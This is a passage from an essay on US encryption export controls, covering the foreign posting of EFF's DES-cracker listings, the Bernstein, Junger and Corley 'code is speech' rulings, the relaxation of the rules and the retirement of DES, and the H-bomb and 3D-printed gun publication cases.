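The code was online within three weeks of the book's release. A volunteer called Teun received his copy on July 26 and scanned the three chapters of listings. By August 4, Young could link to them on a Dutch academic network server. In *README file for Cracking_DES.zip* (teun, 1998), Teun complained that the pages were too small and that he had to correct many spaces and semicolons by hand. He suggested that EFF should have tried scanning the book before publishing it.

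A second group scanned the listings in Belgium that August. *EFF DES Cracker Source Code* (1998), a notice from COSIC, the cryptography research group at the Catholic University of Leuven, said the group had done so because American rules forbade exporting the listings electronically. It said the code was now available "to the cryptographic community outside the USA".

Reinsch was right that turning paper into working code takes effort and introduces errors. But for *Cracking DES* the work took at most nine days, and only one person had to do it, because everyone else could download the result. A one-time delay of nine days does very little to slow the spread of a program. The paper rule would have worked better if each foreign user had needed to scan a separate copy.

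American law may still have applied to the European copies. The EAR covered American-made software anywhere in the world, and under the December 1996 rule encryption software kept its American origin even after someone abroad reworked it. An official could have argued that the Dutch and Belgian files were American software and that sending them to a third country required permission. The obvious reply is that only a book had left the United States, and the regulations did not cover it. EFF wrote that it believed each site was publishing the material legally, and there is no sign that the Bureau ever argued otherwise.

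EFF could not host the files, but it could link to copies on foreign servers. Junger's lawyers had asked the Commerce Department about such links in June 1997, submitting several pages of links to strong encryption programs hosted abroad. The Bureau replied in July that "Professor Junger's activity is not an export" under the regulations. EFF cited this letter in its book a year later and promised to link to any foreign copy it heard about. It also argued that a link is only an address, so banning links would mean banning any mention of where something is, and it doubted that any American court would uphold such a ban.

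EFF's web page later listed the scanned copies, with a warning that EFF had not checked them for accuracy. On the page, EFF cited the Commerce Department's "formal opinion" as making clear that such links were not exports. But that opinion was advisory and addressed only Professor Junger's list of links. Junger quotes an August 1997 follow-up in which the Bureau wrote that links "might, in some applications, involve an export", without saying which applications. EFF had good reason to feel safe because its links were so similar to Junger's, but the Bureau had not promised to treat all links the same way.

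For most of a year, an American could follow a link on EFF's website and download the design of an American machine from a server in Europe. On 6 May 1999, an appeals court panel ruled for Bernstein. The same day, Holman (1999) announced in *Cracking DES on US Soil* that his group had put the book on an American website, "available legally for download" for the first time. The claim that this was legal was his own interpretation of the ruling, issued a few hours earlier.

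## What did the courts decide about source code as speech?

Holman's announcement that the DES cracker code was now legal to post was premature. The day after the ruling of 6 May 1999, the Department of Justice (1999) announced that the export rules "currently remain in full effect", because the decision could not take effect for at least 45 days. The court withdrew the opinion that September, before it took effect, and the case ended four years later without a final ruling from an appeals court. People still often cite Bernstein's case as having struck down the export controls on encryption, and it is the usual source of the slogan "code is speech".

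### Bernstein's program

By 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. It turned a one-way hash function into a cipher. A hash function reduces any input to a short string of fixed length, and a one-way version is one that nobody can practically run backwards. The munitions rules controlled ciphers but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this was absurd, because anyone could easily build a cipher from a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove it. The code he submitted left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

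Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the source code, a paper describing the method, and English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The department told him he needed one for all three. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department said it did not restrict the paper after all.

Judge Marilyn Patel, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss his suit and held that source code was speech, finding "no meaningful difference" between a computer language and "German or French" (Brockmeier, 2003, *Bernstein wins, sort of*). That December she held that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government was already moving regulation of encryption to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules as well. In August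 1997 Patel held that they were also an unconstitutional prior restraint, because they treated encryption software more harshly than other software. She ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone else who used, discussed or published his program.

The order had little practical effect. It covered only Bernstein's work, so EFF could not have relied on it a year later to post the DES cracker code. Within days Patel suspended most of it while the government appealed, leaving Bernstein free to post Snuffle and its updates but no other programs. According to EFF's archive of the case, the appeals court suspended the rest on 22 September 1997 without giving a reason.

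### The 1999 ruling

The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. A three-judge panel ruled for Bernstein, two to one. Fletcher wrote the majority opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

Fletcher first had to decide whether Bernstein could challenge the whole licensing scheme (a "facial challenge") without applying for a licence. Supreme Court precedent allows this if officials have broad discretion over who may speak and if the scheme is closely enough connected to expression. The discretion was easy to show because officials could refuse any licence they thought inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a limit that Fletcher called "little better than no constraint at all".

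The connection to expression was harder to establish. Fletcher relied on sworn statements from cryptographers and programmers, who said they used source code to explain their ideas to one another. She concluded that they used it "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". The government hardly disputed this, but argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without telling anyone anything, and that the rules were aimed only at this function.

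Fletcher answered first that a computer cannot run source code until a compiler has translated it, and that programmers write it for people to read as well as for machines. Second, and more importantly, she reasoned that if any direct function were enough to remove protection, the government could license ordinary speech as soon as computers responded to spoken commands. In a footnote, she remarked that, on the government's theory, the Supreme Court should have begun its draft-card case by asking whether burning the card kept O'Brien warm.

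The government also argued that the export rules were general laws, not aimed at expression. The Supreme Court had given building permit rules as an example of such laws and saw little danger of censorship in them, though officials could use them to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant. Fletcher replied that permit officials rarely get a chance to censor, whereas the export rules regularly put scientists' work in front of an official. She cited the National Research Council's report, in which vendors said they had reason not to voice their complaints because they depended on the regulators' goodwill.

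The remaining question was whether the licensing scheme had the safeguards that *Freedman v. Maryland* requires. The Commerce Department had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department, but the only time limit for a decision was "within a reasonable time", and as Fletcher read the regulations, no court could review the outcome. Officials could therefore delay publication indefinitely, and she held that this made the scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint. Courts recognise an exception for publications that would directly and immediately endanger national security, but the government had not claimed that publishing Snuffle would do so.

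Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas, but thought nearly everyone else wants it to encrypt messages. He therefore considered exporting it closer to conduct than to speech. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his academic work, but not that they were invalid for everyone. Fletcher answered that the government had submitted no evidence that expressive uses were rare.

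The two judges also disagreed about the exception for printed code, which had allowed EFF to publish its book. Nelson thought the exception proved that the rules were not aimed at ideas, because a scholar could freely print an article full of code. Fletcher was not sure that even print was exempt, because the government had reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan.

The majority was less firm than the vote suggests. Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but wrote separately that he saw the validity of Nelson's view and that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

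### What the panel left open

Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she did not decide whether the rules should face strict or intermediate scrutiny.

She also expressed "no opinion" on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Snuffle did not involve any, and nobody had submitted evidence that cryptographers used object code to express ideas. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), Patel had reasoned that object code was also protected because it still contains the text of the source program. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls this a mistake that other courts have wisely not repeated.

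The relief that the panel upheld did cover object code. Patel had declared the rules on encryption software, devices and technology invalid as they applied to Bernstein's publishing, and the government asked the panel to narrow her declaration. Fletcher assumed that the Commerce Department would have controlled object code and equipment even if it could not control source code. But the regulations defined all these things together, and she refused to rewrite them line by line, so she left the declaration as it was. Her decision turned on how officials had drafted one set of regulations, so it does not support the idea that object code is speech.

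### How the case ended

On 21 June 1999 the government asked for a rehearing. On 30 September the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the chief judge's brief order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999) withdrew Fletcher's opinion.

The government had the rehearing postponed from December to March. In January 2000, the Commerce Department issued new rules that let people post much encryption source code if they notified the government. The court cancelled the rehearing that month and returned the case to Patel in April, as both sides had recommended. EFF's *Letter Brief* (2000), filed for Bernstein, accepted that the new rules had changed the case but opposed the government's request to cancel Patel's old injunction. Bernstein's lawyers had offered to leave the injunction suspended, but the government had refused.

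Bernstein then challenged the new rules. His lawyers objected that he had to notify both the Commerce Department and the NSA when he posted source code, but could publish the same code on paper without telling anyone (McCullagh, 2003, *Cold War encryption laws stand, but not as firmly*). The new rules kept the distinction between paper and electronic publication that had led EFF to print its book, though giving notice is a much lighter burden than getting a licence.

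At a hearing in October 2002, Justice Department lawyer Tony Coppolino told Patel that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules. He assured her that officials did not want an e-mail every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these promises and dismissed the case in 2003. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) quotes her as saying that Bernstein could return if there was a "concrete threat of enforcement" against him for a specific activity.

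Accounts differ on the date of the dismissal and the grounds for it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* dates the ruling to 8 July 2003 and says Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not suffered the kind of harm that lets someone sue. Brockmeier gives 28 July for the claims against the Commerce Department and October for those against the State Department. Bernstein's summary on cr.yp.to says the case was not ripe, meaning the dispute was not yet concrete enough to decide. On either ground, Patel did not have to decide whether the rules then in force were constitutional.

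Rozenshtein writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, but Bernstein's dated list of the filings and orders, *Bernstein v. United States*, records no settlement. Rozenshtein may have been thinking of Peter Junger, who did settle.

Bernstein won four decisions against earlier versions of the export rules, but his case did not strike the rules down for good. The Clearinghouse lists the government as the winner and the relief granted as "None". In March 2003, more than three years after the court withdrew the 1999 decision, EFF's archive still described it as "striking down the Export Administration Regulations". Lawyers and judges still quote Fletcher's opinion for its reasoning, but no court has to follow it. Patel's rulings were never withdrawn, but as trial court decisions they do not bind other judges, and they concerned rules that the government has since replaced.

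### Junger v. Daley

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Bureau of Export Administration told him that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software.

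Judge James Gwin ruled against Peter Junger in 1998. Gwin considered encryption source code "inherently functional" and no different from hardware that encrypts. He thought people overwhelmingly exported it to transfer that function, not to communicate ideas. Judge Nelson quoted this reasoning at length in his dissent in Bernstein's case.

The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and three other states, reversed Gwin's decision in April 2000. Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an "expressive means" for programmers to share what they know about programming. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Martin agreed that code also performs functions, but he thought courts should consider this when weighing the government's reasons for regulating the code, not when deciding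 whether the First Amendment protects it.

For that stage Martin pointed to a fairly demanding version of intermediate scrutiny, the test from the draft-card case. The government would have to show that the harms it feared were "real, not merely conjectural", and that its rule would reduce them directly and materially. Judge Richey had applied the draft-card test in Karn's case without examining whether controlling the disk did any good. Under Martin's version, a judge would have had to ask whether foreigners could already get the same ciphers elsewhere.

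Martin did not apply the test himself. He accepted that national security can outweigh free speech, but could not determine from the record whether it did here. The government had also changed its rules since oral argument. He therefore sent the case back to the trial court, which would first have to decide whether Junger could still challenge the rules as a whole.

Junger then settled. In a note in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, he explained that he did not want to risk his appeals court victory, although he considered the new rules constitutionally questionable. The settlement kept Martin's opinion in force. That opinion binds federal trial courts in the Sixth Circuit, and courts elsewhere may follow it. One later decision, *Green v. U.S. Department of Justice*, quotes Martin's sentence about expressive means from the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

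Most people expected a different case to last. In *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blogger who writes about cryptography regulation admits to having early doubts about this one. The blogger had thought that a mathematician who wanted to publish his own research made a stronger plaintiff than a law professor who could have taught his course without the code.

### Universal City Studios v. Corley

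The third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), concerned DVD copy protection rather than export controls. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two other states, reviewed an injunction against distributing source code for a program that unlocked that protection.

The court agreed that the code was speech. In a passage that Digital Law Online reproduces, it reasoned that programmers almost inevitably communicate in code, "much as musicians use notes". Protecting only descriptions of code would hamper their discussions, just as musicians would struggle if they could describe a score but not show the notes. Under the court's test, instructions count as speech if they communicate information that a person can understand. This test is broader than Fletcher's, which relied on evidence about how cryptographers in particular used source code.

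The court agreed with the defendants that code is speech but still upheld the injunction against posting it. Rozenshtein quotes the court's reason, that the injunction was a "content-neutral regulation with an incidental effect on a speech component". It was aimed at what the program did to a DVD when someone ran it, not at what a reader could learn from the code. The Second Circuit has not withdrawn the decision, which binds federal trial courts in that circuit.

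Like EFF's code, the DVD program was written to break encryption, whereas Snuffle was written to provide it. An official who wanted to stop EFF from posting its code could have argued similarly that the restriction was aimed at the codebreaking and not the engineering lesson. But the interest at stake would have been different, because the DVD program unlocked products that copyright owners were selling, while EFF's machine attacked a public government standard.

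### What "code is speech" leaves out

The slogan combines three claims: that some code is expressive, that a rule restricting it must therefore pass a constitutional test, and that the rule fails the test. Anyone who wants to publish code despite a licensing rule needs all three to be true. The table also includes Karn's case for comparison.

| Ruling | Is the code expressive? | Test | Did the restriction fail? | Force today |
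|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karn, trial court, 1996 | Assumed, not decided | Intermediate scrutiny | No | Binds no other court |
| Bernstein, trial court, 1996–97 | Yes | Prior restraint | Yes | Binds no other court, and the rules have changed |
| Bernstein, Ninth Circuit panel, 1999 | Yes, for source code as cryptographers use it | Prior restraint | Yes | None (withdrawn) |
| Junger, Sixth Circuit, 2000 | Yes, for source code | Intermediate scrutiny, described but not applied | Not decided | Binding in the Sixth Circuit |
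| Corley, Second Circuit, 2001 | Yes | Intermediate scrutiny | No | Binding in the Second Circuit |

The claim that some code is expressive is well supported, at least for source code. The government accepted in both export cases that programmers can use source code to convey ideas, and Nelson agreed in his dissent.

The best objection comes from Orin Kerr, a law professor whom Rozenshtein quotes. Kerr thought Martin's reasoning would make everything speech, because everything is an expressive means of conveying information about itself. Handing someone a new padlock is the best way to explain how it works, and robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but neither is speech.

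This is a fair criticism of Martin's sentence, but it is weaker against Fletcher's opinion. She had evidence that cryptographers used source code as a written language to discuss their work, which locksmiths do not do with padlocks. Unfortunately for publishers, the court withdrew her opinion. Rozenshtein suggests a more modest reading of Bernstein's case, that something does not stop being speech just because it is code. All the rulings in the table are consistent with that reading.

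The test a court applies depends mostly on the kind of restriction, and much less on the code. Fletcher treated the export rules as a prior restraint because people needed an official's permission before they could publish. All three judges on her panel agreed that it was irrelevant to that question whether the government was concerned with ideas or only with function. In Corley's case nobody had to apply for a licence. An injunction can also be a prior restraint, but it does not leave an official free to choose who may publish, which was Fletcher's main complaint about the export rules. The two decisions are therefore compatible, even though the publisher won only the first.

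Only the Bernstein rulings support the claim that an export rule fails the First Amendment test. In a 2026 post against export controls on AI models, EFF wrote that courts in the encryption cases recognised that software conveys ideas and that the government "was overreaching". The point about software conveying ideas is still the law in two circuits, but the claim of overreach rests on Patel's rulings and the withdrawn opinion.

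Even if Fletcher's opinion were still in force, it would not rule out all licensing of source code. She wrote that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as distinct from encryption products, would seem to strike "deep into the heartland of the First Amendment", but this was a comment, not part of her holding. She held unconstitutional only a scheme with no clear criteria, no firm deadline and no review by a court. The government could have added all three and tried again, but it never had to because it relaxed the rules before the larger panel could hear the case.

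## Why were the encryption controls loosened, and did the book contribute?

The government loosened its encryption controls in four main steps between September 1998 and October 2000. The Commerce Department announced the first step six days before the start of RSA's July 1998 contest, which EFF's machine won, so neither the machine nor the book, published the same month, started the process. The machine and book did more to discredit DES than to loosen the export rules. Commercial pressure and the failure of key recovery account for most of the loosening, and the lawsuits probably account for the new freedom to post source code.

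### The sequence of rules

| Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|
| 22 September 1998 | Banks and other financial institutions in 45 countries can receive encryption of any strength |
| 31 December 1998 | 56-bit products no longer need a key-recovery plan; several more industries can receive any strength |
| 14 January 2000 | Private customers almost everywhere can receive any strength after a review; anyone can post source code after giving notice |
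| 19 October 2000 | Nearly all products can go to any user, governments included, in the European Union and eight other countries |
| 6 June 2002 | Mass-market products of any strength need no licence for most countries after a 30-day review |
| 25 June 2010 | A one-time company registration replaces most 30-day reviews |
| 7 January 2011 | Published object code leaves the EAR |
| 29 March 2021 | Most people who post source code no longer need to give notice |

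In 1998 officials relaxed the rules in stages, by type of customer. The September rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), covered banks. The bureau's December rule, also titled *Encryption Items* (1998), added insurers, health organisations, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Under it, a foreign online shop could use strong American encryption to take orders and payments but not for general messaging, and its customers could not use it to write to one another. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, called this "only limited relief" (Davidson, 1998, *New Crypto Regs*).

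In January 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) made a much bigger change. After a technical review, a company could sell encryption of any key length to any private customer outside seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. It could also sell "retail" products to foreign governments.

Anyone could publish source code online without a review, provided they sent the Bureau the web address or a copy by the time it went up. They did not have to screen the people who downloaded it. EFF could probably have posted its two C programs on these terms eighteen months after printing them.

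At first, this exception covered only source code. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) extended it to object code that people compiled from published source code and gave away. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) then dropped the distinction between source code that was free for commercial use and source code that required a royalty.

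The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed published object code from the EAR. Officials reasoned that anyone can download a published program, so controlling it achieved nothing. The same is true of published source code, but they left that under the EAR. For a while, published object code was therefore less restricted than published source code, even though judges had been less willing to protect object code.

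By 2021 published source code was outside the EAR too, as long as its publisher had given any required notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2021) ended the notice requirement for everything except "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no standards body has adopted and nobody has otherwise published. The Bureau expected this to cut the number of notices by 80%.

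Encryption is still controlled. Under the 2021 rule, companies still had to classify many products that were not for the mass market, and some exports to foreign governments still needed a licence. The exception for published code does not cover source code that a company keeps to itself. Embargoes on particular countries also continue.

The controls on codebreaking equipment loosened least. The October 2000 rule excluded this equipment when it loosened controls on exports to Europe. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) simplified most other encryption exports, it kept every existing licence requirement for codebreaking products, citing the "utmost sensitivity" of the technology behind them. An American company would probably find it harder to sell a foreign government a machine like EFF's than the cipher that machine attacked.

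### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States coordinates its export control list with other countries through the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states (33 in 1998) to control the same weapons and dual-use goods. It is not a treaty, and each member writes and enforces its own rules.

In December 1998 the members revised their encryption entries, freeing most products with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. They also tightened the list by removing encryption from a general exemption for mass-market software, which had previously covered encryption of any strength. The American government wanted this kind of result, and had appointed a special envoy, David Aaron, to press other countries for common controls. But the members dropped the 64-bit limit in December 2000, and the United States followed in 2002.

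The Wassenaar lists also exempt technology and software "in the public domain", which means anything available without restrictions, other than copyright, on sharing it further. This exemption still covered encryption software after the 1998 revision, so the American licence requirement for posting source code was stricter than the international agreement. The arrangement therefore did not oblige the Netherlands or Belgium to act against the volunteers who posted EFF's listings, and the United States could let people post source code in January 2000 without asking its partners.

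The Wassenaar Arrangement explains little of the American relaxation. It accounts for the formal release of weaker encryption products from export controls, but by 2000 the valuable part of the new policy was permission to export strong encryption.

### What officials said

Vice President Al Gore announced the second step on 16 September 1998. In the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998), his colleagues attributed it to the needs of electronic commerce and to talks with industry, which Gore had asked them to intensify that March. John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, said his department needed strong encryption because it wrote about 10 million paychecks a month and sent 95% of its communications over public networks.

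A year later officials announced the policy behind the January 2000 rule. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Hamre said the Defense Department had written the first draft of the new strategy. When a reporter asked whether corporate pressure was behind it, he said no. He also denied that the strategy was a relaxation, calling it "a very different approach" with simpler rules.

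Janet Reno, the attorney general, gave the same answer when a reporter asked her. But in her prepared remarks a few minutes earlier, she had said the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls". Officials who would not admit to relaxing the controls are not reliable sources on why they did it, though Hamre's claim about the first draft is specific enough to take seriously.

### Business and Congress

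The 1998 relaxations closely match what companies needed to do business online. The government loosened controls for banks first, then for insurers and merchants, while keeping private messaging restricted. This pattern is hard to explain unless commerce was the main reason.

Congress gave the companies leverage. According to *Encryption*, a chapter of a Commerce Department report from early 1999, the Congress of 1997 and 1998 considered several bills on encryption exports but never held a floor vote on any of them. By September 1999, two new versions, the SAFE and PROTECT bills, worried the administration enough that Hamre said his department would ask for a veto of SAFE, which he said would make only spies safe. He had also asked two committee chairmen to help stop such legislation.

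Hamre said he objected to the bills because they would abolish technical reviews before export and reports afterwards. The new policy kept both and gave companies most of the commercial market. It looks very much as if the government gave up what it could do without to avoid a worse law. Gore was also running for president and had reason to want Silicon Valley's support, but Reno remembered only about two meetings with him on the policy.

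Companies argued that foreign rivals were taking their customers, but the Commerce Department was unconvinced. In its report, the department cited a December 1997 survey that counted 656 foreign encryption products from 29 countries, against 963 American ones, and concluded that American dominance was not seriously threatened. It admitted that some foreign sellers used the American controls as a marketing tool.

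Foreign competition is a much better explanation for the October 2000 change. The European Union had just eased encryption exports among its members and eight other countries, and the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) gave American companies the same freedom to export to those countries. The Bureau of Export Administration had promised in January to respond if Europe eased its controls.

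Officials may also have been able to give way because they rarely refused a licence. In the 1998 fiscal year the Commerce Department received 1,753 licence applications for encryption, refused 13 and returned another 165 without a decision. These figures leave out companies that never applied because they expected trouble, and some approvals came with conditions. Still, officials were putting a lot of effort into licensing for few refusals, and a review before export gave them much of the same information.

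In 1996 the National Research Council committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually without abolishing them, and making 56-bit DES easy to export. The government eventually did both. But it took more than two years to free 56-bit products from the controls, and nobody at either briefing mentioned the committee. Its report probably made relaxing the controls more respectable without determining when that happened.

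### The failure of key recovery

The 1996 policy depended on companies building products that would let officials obtain a user's key. The White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) reports that more than 60 companies had filed plans to do so by September 1998. Companies had to file such a plan before they could export 56-bit products, so the number of filings is little evidence of whether customers wanted key recovery. Many commenters on the 1996 rule told the Bureau that its criteria were too bureaucratic and legalistic.

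In 1998 the government stopped requiring the plans and the progress reports. It also began to favour "recoverable" products, in which a company's network administrator could read messages and hand them over. These gave the police some access without outside agents holding everyone's keys. By 1999 recoverability had become optional for most exports.

In return for the looser controls, the police got a promise of money for an FBI technical support centre, which would look for other ways to read encrypted evidence. Reno conceded that the new policy would lead more terrorists and criminals to use encryption. She hoped the centre and existing legal powers would be enough.

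This cause best explains why officials dropped the condition on 56-bit exports. Once they stopped expecting a worldwide system for holding keys, the condition only created paperwork.

### The lawsuits

The courts had little to do with the relaxations of 1998. Corcoran (1998), in *U.S. to Ease Limits on Export of Data-Scrambling Technology*, reported in the *Washington Post* both the new policy for banks and the government's recent win in Peter Junger's case. Judge Patel had ruled for Daniel Bernstein by then, but her order was on hold. Even a victory for both men would not have let a company sell finished products to a foreign bank, because they wanted to publish source code.

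The source-code exception of January 2000, by contrast, came only after the Ninth Circuit panel had ruled for Bernstein, and two months before a larger panel was due to rehear the case. It removed the licence requirement that Bernstein was challenging. People who commented on the 1996 rule had asked the Bureau to treat published encryption software like other published software, but in September 1998 the Bureau acknowledged the request and did nothing about it.

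The Bureau said it loosened the controls "in part" to take account of the open-source approach to software development, in which programmers publish their code for others to use and change. It did not give its other reasons. The stated reason is plausible because open source was growing quickly at the time. But the timing of the change and its close fit with Bernstein's complaint make it likely that government lawyers also wanted to avoid a binding ruling against the government.

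### What EFF's machine and book contributed

The timing counts against giving EFF much credit. Gore had promised in October 1996 to "liberalize" the controls (White House, *Statement of the Vice President*, 1996). In May 1997 the government agreed to let banks have encryption of any strength, though it still wanted spare keys and case-by-case licences. Daley dropped both conditions on 7 July 1998, six days before EFF's machine began trying to decrypt RSA's message.

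The September 1998 announcement came after the machine, but officials had to decide something that autumn anyway because the permission to export 56-bit products was due to expire at the end of the year. They could have let it lapse or renewed it with the same conditions, but they made it permanent and dropped the key-recovery plans. The 1999 relaxation also followed a timetable. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) points out that officials had promised to review the policy in a year and announced the result exactly one year later.

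EFF's result may have made the 1998 decision to loosen the controls easier. It is hard to argue that 56-bit encryption is too dangerous to export when a part-time team has just broken it. An intelligence agency that wanted to keep reading foreign messages could also accept exports of a cipher it could break. The 56-bit limit that the Wassenaar members set that December is consistent with this reasoning, but equally consistent with the older American policy.

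Nobody at either White House briefing mentioned the machine or the book. This is weak evidence that they had no influence, because officials had good reason to avoid the subject. Robert Litt, one of the speakers in 1998, had testified to the Senate about how hard it was to crack DES, and the machine had just undercut his testimony.

The machine could also have contributed indirectly, by making the government's concession worthless. At the end of 1998 American companies became free to sell 56-bit products almost anywhere, just as their customers were learning not to trust those products. That gave the companies another reason to demand looser controls, though they were already doing so. On the day of the bank announcement, the head of the lobbying group Americans for Computer Privacy told Corcoran that his members wanted "a blanket lifting of restrictions with individual prohibitions", which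 is close to what they got in 2000.

The case that the book helped loosen the controls is weaker than the case that the machine did. The PGP books had already shown, a year earlier, that restricting code to paper did little to slow its spread. Officials also kept the distinction between paper and electronic copies in January 2000, which they might not have done if embarrassment over the paper exception had driven the reform.

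Without EFF, the controls would most likely have loosened in the same order and at about the same time, though the condition on 56-bit exports might have lasted a little longer. A Cato Institute commentary written at the time attributed the 1999 announcement to the general arguments that nobody could stop software from spreading over the Internet and that foreign companies also sold encryption. EFF's book illustrated the first argument well, but so did many other examples.

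### The retirement of DES

The machine had a clearer effect on confidence in DES, although the government had begun looking for a replacement before EFF built it. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) renewed DES in 1993, it said it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review, in 1998. In January 1997 it announced a public competition for a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), and that September it asked for designs that could use keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. The contest message that EFF's machine decrypted in July 1998 called for the same three key lengths.

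People were still unsure how long they could safely keep using DES in the meantime, and EFF's result settled the question for most of them. In October 1999 NIST renewed the standard one last time, but made triple DES the preferred version and allowed single DES only in older systems. NIST would probably have reached this position without EFF, since the volunteer networks had already weakened the case for DES and banks had been working on a triple-DES standard for several years. But it might well have taken longer, because a search by a large network of volunteers was easier to dismiss than a search by one machine.

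NIST chose the winner of its competition in October 2000 and made it a federal standard in November 2001. The designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, were Belgian, and Rijmen worked in the Leuven research group that had scanned EFF's listings in 1998. The US government, which had tried for years to keep strong American encryption from foreigners, had adopted a foreign cipher for its own use. NIST withdrew DES in May 2005 and allowed triple DES for encrypting new data until the end of 2023.

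## What happened when the published design was for a weapon?

EFF's book put secrets at risk, but anyone who felt threatened could switch to a stronger cipher. Weapon designs are a harder test of the right to publish because people can't protect themselves from a bomb or a gun so easily. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Since 2013 the Texas company Defense Distributed has fought federal and state officials over computer files for 3D-printed guns.

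### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Officials replied that parts of it were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued.

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Nobody may disclose such data with reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The magazine maintained that everything in the article was already public. The government disagreed, and argued that it could censor even public facts once someone had assembled them into something dangerous.

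Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country needs a large industry and many specialists to build a hydrogen bomb. But he thought it could save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid dead ends. He also said the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources, and the physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that they were not in the public literature.

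Warren's main argument was that wrongly allowing the article would be far worse than wrongly stopping it. Stopping it would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that could be put right later, whereas allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". This "disparity of risk", as he called it, persuaded him that the article fell within the very narrow exception to the rule against prior restraints, for which the Supreme Court's example was troop movements in wartime.

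Warren also had to deal with the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. He pointed out that the history described events at least three years old, and that the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. He thought the most important difference was that a specific statute forbade the disclosure in the case before him.

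### What the injunction is worth as precedent

The injunction lasted until the information became public. According to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, other newspapers published it, the government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article that November. *The H-Bomb Case* puts the ban at six months and nineteen days.

The ruling has very little formal weight as precedent because it was a trial judge's preliminary order. No appeals court decided whether it was correct, and no other court has to follow it. Warren expected the case to go to the Supreme Court and recalled the warning that "bad cases make bad law". The Atomic Energy Act is also unusual in making information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, which Congress has never done for all information about ciphers.

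But Warren added that he would have granted the injunction even without the statute, because the harm was likely to be direct, immediate and irreparable. A government lawyer could quote that sentence in a case about another technology. The Federation of American Scientists had already suggested in its brief to him that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish.

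The case also undercuts EFF's belief that the government could not persuade a judge it had power over printed text. Warren knew he was restraining a magazine and believed that no American court had ever issued an order quite like it, but he issued it anyway. He would surely have found it much easier to leave a book about a DES cracker alone, but the reason would have been the smaller danger rather than the printed format.

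### The gun files and the State Department

Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed in 2012 to make designs for 3D-printed guns available to everyone. In May 2013 it posted files for a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department warned that the files might be technical data under the munitions rules, which had once covered encryption, and told the company to remove them until officials had decided. The company complied. *3D Printed Speech* (Huang, 2022) recounts that by then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, and some had reposted them elsewhere. According to Lawfare, the department eventually ruled that six of the original files were under its control.

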